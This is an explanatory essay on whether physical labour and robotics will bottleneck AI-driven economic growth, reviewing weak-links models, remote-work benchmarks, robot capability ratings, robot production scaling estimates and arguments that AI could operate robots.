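Economists who write about weak links rarely single out robots. Jones and Tonetti list tasks they expect people to keep doing for decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. Rewiring is mostly a problem of dexterity and movement, but the business deal requires judgement and trust, and professional sport would lose much of its appeal if machines played it.

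In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones notes that in research, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. In his slides, he also uses the example of radiologists. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that we should stop training them. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job.

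Some of these weak links disappear if AI can do all remote work. A drop-in remote worker can, by definition, choose the hypothesis as well as test it on a computer. But neither robots nor better software would remove laws that require a human signature, or customers who insist on dealing with a person. So people might still have some tasks to do even if robots could do any physical job, though those tasks might make up a much smaller share of the economy.

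### Replies to the weak-links argument

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out several ways AI could weaken the bottlenecks. Coey was responding to the January draft, but Version 0.4 has the same basic structure.

Firms can aim research at whatever is holding them back. A shortage of electricians, for example, would raise their wages and make a robot electrician far more valuable to invent. The model leaves this out because its new ideas improve machines across all tasks at once. This is a strong objection to projecting past rates of automation forward, but it does not remove the limit during a robotics lag, because the robots still have to be developed and built. How much targeted research helps depends on how long that takes.

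Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose number, unlike the number of people, can grow with investment. Jones and Tonetti's model already lets capital take over tasks from people, so the addition would matter mainly if digital workers improved or multiplied much faster than other machines. Even then, they could increase only the supply of remote work, because they have no bodies. This reply is therefore much stronger against the claim that AI as a whole will bring slow growth than against the claim that physical tasks will limit growth.

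AI could also make people better at the tasks they keep, for example by guiding manual workers through headsets, as discussed on Epoch AI's podcast. Jones and Tonetti's simulations assume that people improve at their tasks by only 0.5% a year, a figure they chose by introspection. If AI doubled what each manual worker could do, it would double the economy's ceiling too. Their historical data don't rule this out, since AI of this kind did not exist for most of the period.

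That illustrates Coey's broader point that relationships estimated from past decades may not hold for a technology as different as AI. For example, AI might help scientists combine earlier findings and choose better experiments, so that research slows down less as the easy discoveries run out. Coey does not model how large any of these effects would be, and acknowledges that suggesting extensions is much easier than modelling them.

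Other critics accept a low σ but expect the remaining tasks to be automated much sooner. If general-purpose robots could match people at most physical work by around 2030, human labour would stop being the main weak link, and the σ between it and remote work would hardly matter. Energy might limit growth instead. Jones expects the change to take decades and cites self-driving cars as an example of slow progress. More than 20 years after the American military's research agency held its 2005 race for driverless vehicles, people still do most of the driving.

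## How far robots lag and how fast they could catch up

The robotics lag had not begun by mid-2026, because AI was still far from doing most remote work. How long the lag lasts will depend on how soon robots become capable and how quickly factories can then make many millions of them.

### How much remote work AI can do

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients have paid for. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark uses 240 of the 550 projects collected from 358 freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork. They include floor plans, animations, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and three human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The score is the share of projects for which most evaluators think a reasonable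 client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the professional's.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Early reports gave 16.1% because American export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026).

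Part of the rise came from a better setup. In July, a second agent criticised each piece of work and sent it back for revision, and Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $30 at launch.

The index covers only some remote work and leaves out jobs with direct client contact, such as customer service and tutoring. Its projects are also well defined and self-contained, so Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, warn that even a high score would not mean AI could take over whole digital professions. But the index includes a lot of visual design, and AI may do better in offices that mostly produce text and code.

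The July results also predate the newest models. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* is a different test of professional computer work, on which a version of Gemini 4 passed 46% of 122 tasks and GPT-6 Astra passed 43%. The two tests use different tasks and standards, so these scores don't show that AI's abilities have tripled since July.

### What robots can do

Epoch AI's *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) rates robots on 14 physical tasks. It covers only robots that act on their own, which excludes most factory robots because they repeat programmed movements.

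| Stage | What robots have achieved | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills, with severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects such as keys, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Most of the required skills, with reasonable reliability in controlled settings | Sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
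| Pilot deployment | Real use in a limited area | Delivering food, transporting people inside buildings |
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven value | Picking items in warehouses, navigating underwater |

Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed robotic arm, picks thousands of kinds of items at close to human speed and calls a person when it gets stuck. In the best furniture-assembly demonstration, a robot positions the planks of a simple shelf while a person drives all the screws. Robots have grilled meat and made sandwiches, but no general-purpose robot has cooked pasta or made a salad.

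Rivière and Denain say the main obstacle is transfer, the ability to handle new objects and places without extensive retraining. A robot made by the company Physical Intelligence can unlock a lockbox and a door, but nobody has shown it opening a lock it was not trained on. Amazon can arrange a warehouse around its robots, but a building site changes every day, which makes construction and repairs especially hard to automate. An economy short of physical labour would need a lot of both.

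A Physical Intelligence model trained on data from about 104 homes could tidy bedrooms it had never seen. The roboticist Benjie Holson designed household challenges that he thought would require better hands and a sense of touch. Robots with cameras and simple grippers met most of them within months, and Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" such machines (*He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*). But Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded only about 52% of the time on these challenges.

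According to Stanford's AI Index, robots fail at about 88% of household tasks (Ticong 2026, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*). Fable 5 failed almost as often on freelance projects, but those took professionals a median of 11.5 hours, while most chores take minutes.

### From capable robots to enough robots

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) asked how quickly factories could increase production if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output had been doubling every six months, but mostly to supply researchers and marketing departments, so the trend is weak evidence of demand for useful robots.

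Precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb, are the parts most likely to run short. A basic humanoid needs six reducers of one common type, and manufacturers make about 3 million of those a year worldwide. Even if robot makers bought every one, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers each robot needs.

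New factories also take time to build, at least 6–9 months in China and usually two years or more in the West, though an American car plant can switch to a new product in 6–10 months. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas. It would take about 40,000 people to build those factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production could clearly reach 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5–10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively, but think more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. They assume that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion, and that robots do not build other robots.

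Ten million robots a year is still a small number compared with the billions of people who do physical work. Suppose production starts at that level and doubles every year. After *n* years, factories will have made 10 × (2^n − 1) million robots in total, which is 630 million after six years and 1.27 billion after seven. If the first year is 2031, the total passes one billion in 2037, almost a decade after the surge in demand.

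The table shows the year in which the total would pass one billion under other assumptions.

| Robots made in the first year | Production doubles every year | Production doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million | Year 9 | Year 15 |
| 10 million | Year 7 | Year 11 |
| 30 million | Year 6 | Year 8 |

In Sevilla and Edelman's scenario, the world builds hundreds of millions of robots or more in about three years. That would therefore require a much larger starting industry or much faster growth than this example assumes.

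The example counts the robots made but leaves out wear, working hours and speed. Wear would matter little while production kept doubling. Even if each robot lasted only three years, about 1.1 billion would be in service at the end of the seventh year. Hours and speed matter more. A robot that works 20 hours every day puts in 3.5 times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week. But Rivière and Denain found that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people. At those speeds, each robot would do the work of about 0.35 to 1.2 people.

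Other kinds of robot would add to the total. Manufacturers made about 570,000 robotic arms and 16 million drones in 2025. A self-driving excavator can also replace far more labour than a humanoid with a shovel.

### AI directing people, then robots building robots

In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note for the organisation Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect advanced AI to speed up physical production in three stages. First, AI directs human workers. Robots then take over physical work, including building more robots, so their numbers multiply. Eventually, very small machines build things faster than large ones can. Davidson and Hadshar describe the note as rough.

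For the first stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that real-time guidance from AI could double what each manual worker produces, that better organisation could triple that, and that displaced office workers could double the number of manual workers. The combined factor is 12, which they round to 10.

All three factors look generous. The first assumes that AI can make average workers nearly as good as the best, but a headset can't give them strength or years of practice. The most productive firms owe part of their lead to better equipment. And moving every remote worker into a manual job would increase the number of manual workers by only about half. Even so, a threefold gain from all three together would triple the ceiling that weak links place on output, before there were many robots.

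In the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar tentatively expect the number of robots to double in about a year at first. Growth would speed up as robots became cheaper to make, and the growth rate might double after the robot population had doubled one to five times. They still expect physical automation to start later than cognitive automation and to proceed more slowly. Companies can run millions of copies of a new AI system almost at once, but they would need years to make millions of humanoid robots, even after inventing a perfect one.

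### Is control the missing part?

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later used them to build structures underwater and perform surgery. So machines can already do skilled physical work when a competent person controls them. They don't need human-like hands either, since some amputees farm and weld with a hook that has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

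The argument is strongest if "every remote job" includes operating robots remotely. Steering a robot over the internet is remote work, so an AI that could do all remote work could steer robots by definition. But few people have such jobs today, so AI could automate most remote work, including nearly all accounting and programming, without learning to control a robot well. Besiroglu's distinction between most remote tasks and all of them could therefore change the length of the lag by years.

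A skilled person operating a robot remotely can pick up an unfamiliar object without hundreds of practice runs, while the same robot under its own software may fail. This suggests that control is often a bigger obstacle to transfer than the robot's body, at least for light work. Holson's experience supports this, since better training succeeded where he had expected robots to need new hardware.

However, AI models that are skilled at remote work are not yet good at controlling robots. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) describes experiments that connected general-purpose language models to real and simulated robots. When the models directed a simulated arm's movements themselves, they completed at most 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. None of them got a collapsed humanoid to stand up. Controlling a walking robot in real time takes about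 83 commands a second, but the models could issue only one every few seconds, so the researchers paused the simulation while the models decided.

The models did much better when they supervised a controller already trained to move the robot. On most tasks the controller did better alone, but the strongest models helped with some tasks it could not do by itself. Newer models generally did better than older ones. Berman and colleagues did not test the most recent models, and none of those they tested could do every remote job, so their results don't refute Binder. But the results suggest that a general model would leave fast movements to a specialised controller, which engineers would have to train on physical data.

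Such data is scarce. People have left a huge written record of office work, but Davidson and Hadshar note that recording physical tasks is expensive. Engineers commonly teach a robot a task by having a person steer it through the task hundreds of times. Google DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations to reach a 70% success rate on an easy version of lacing shoes, and 3,000 to reach 40% on a messier version. Training across many tasks and places should reduce the number of demonstrations needed for each new task or place, as Physical Intelligence's bedroom results suggest. AI operators could also collect data around the clock, but only if there were enough robots to practise on. The data shortage would therefore be worst at the beginning and ease as robot production grew.

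Cheap robots would give companies a strong reason to get past that stage. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced labour that costs $30 an hour. A robot three to ten times slower than a person would take between four months and a little over a year, which would still be an excellent investment before repairs and running costs.

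### How quickly an automated economy could grow

Binder estimated growth after full automation using American government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. Binder replaced the human workers in those industries with robots and computer chips, so that investment could expand labour too. Physical output, as distinct from GDP, could then double about once a year with the production methods of 2017, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays.

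Binder also replies to the weak-links argument. If people were still needed for one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. With two thirds of tasks still needing people, the same reasoning allows output to rise by only half. Binder's reply is therefore much stronger near the end of the robotics lag than at the beginning.

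Reaching full automation would take time even if AI could operate robots perfectly from the start. Binder expects the early build-out to last several years. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two, while robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. That robot output is higher than Denain and Rivière's 5–10 million a year, as one would expect if AI directed the work and robots helped with it. AI could also redesign robots to use fewer reducers and help inexperienced people build factories. But at first, people would still have to do most of the physical work, such as pouring concrete and installing machine tools.

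The delay would be shorter if companies had built a large robot industry by the time AI could do most remote work. If production doubled every year, starting at 30 million robots a year instead of 3 million would mean reaching a billion robots about three years sooner. But companies have reason to expand early only if robots are already useful, and robots were still at the laboratory stage in most of the tasks Rivière and Denain rated.
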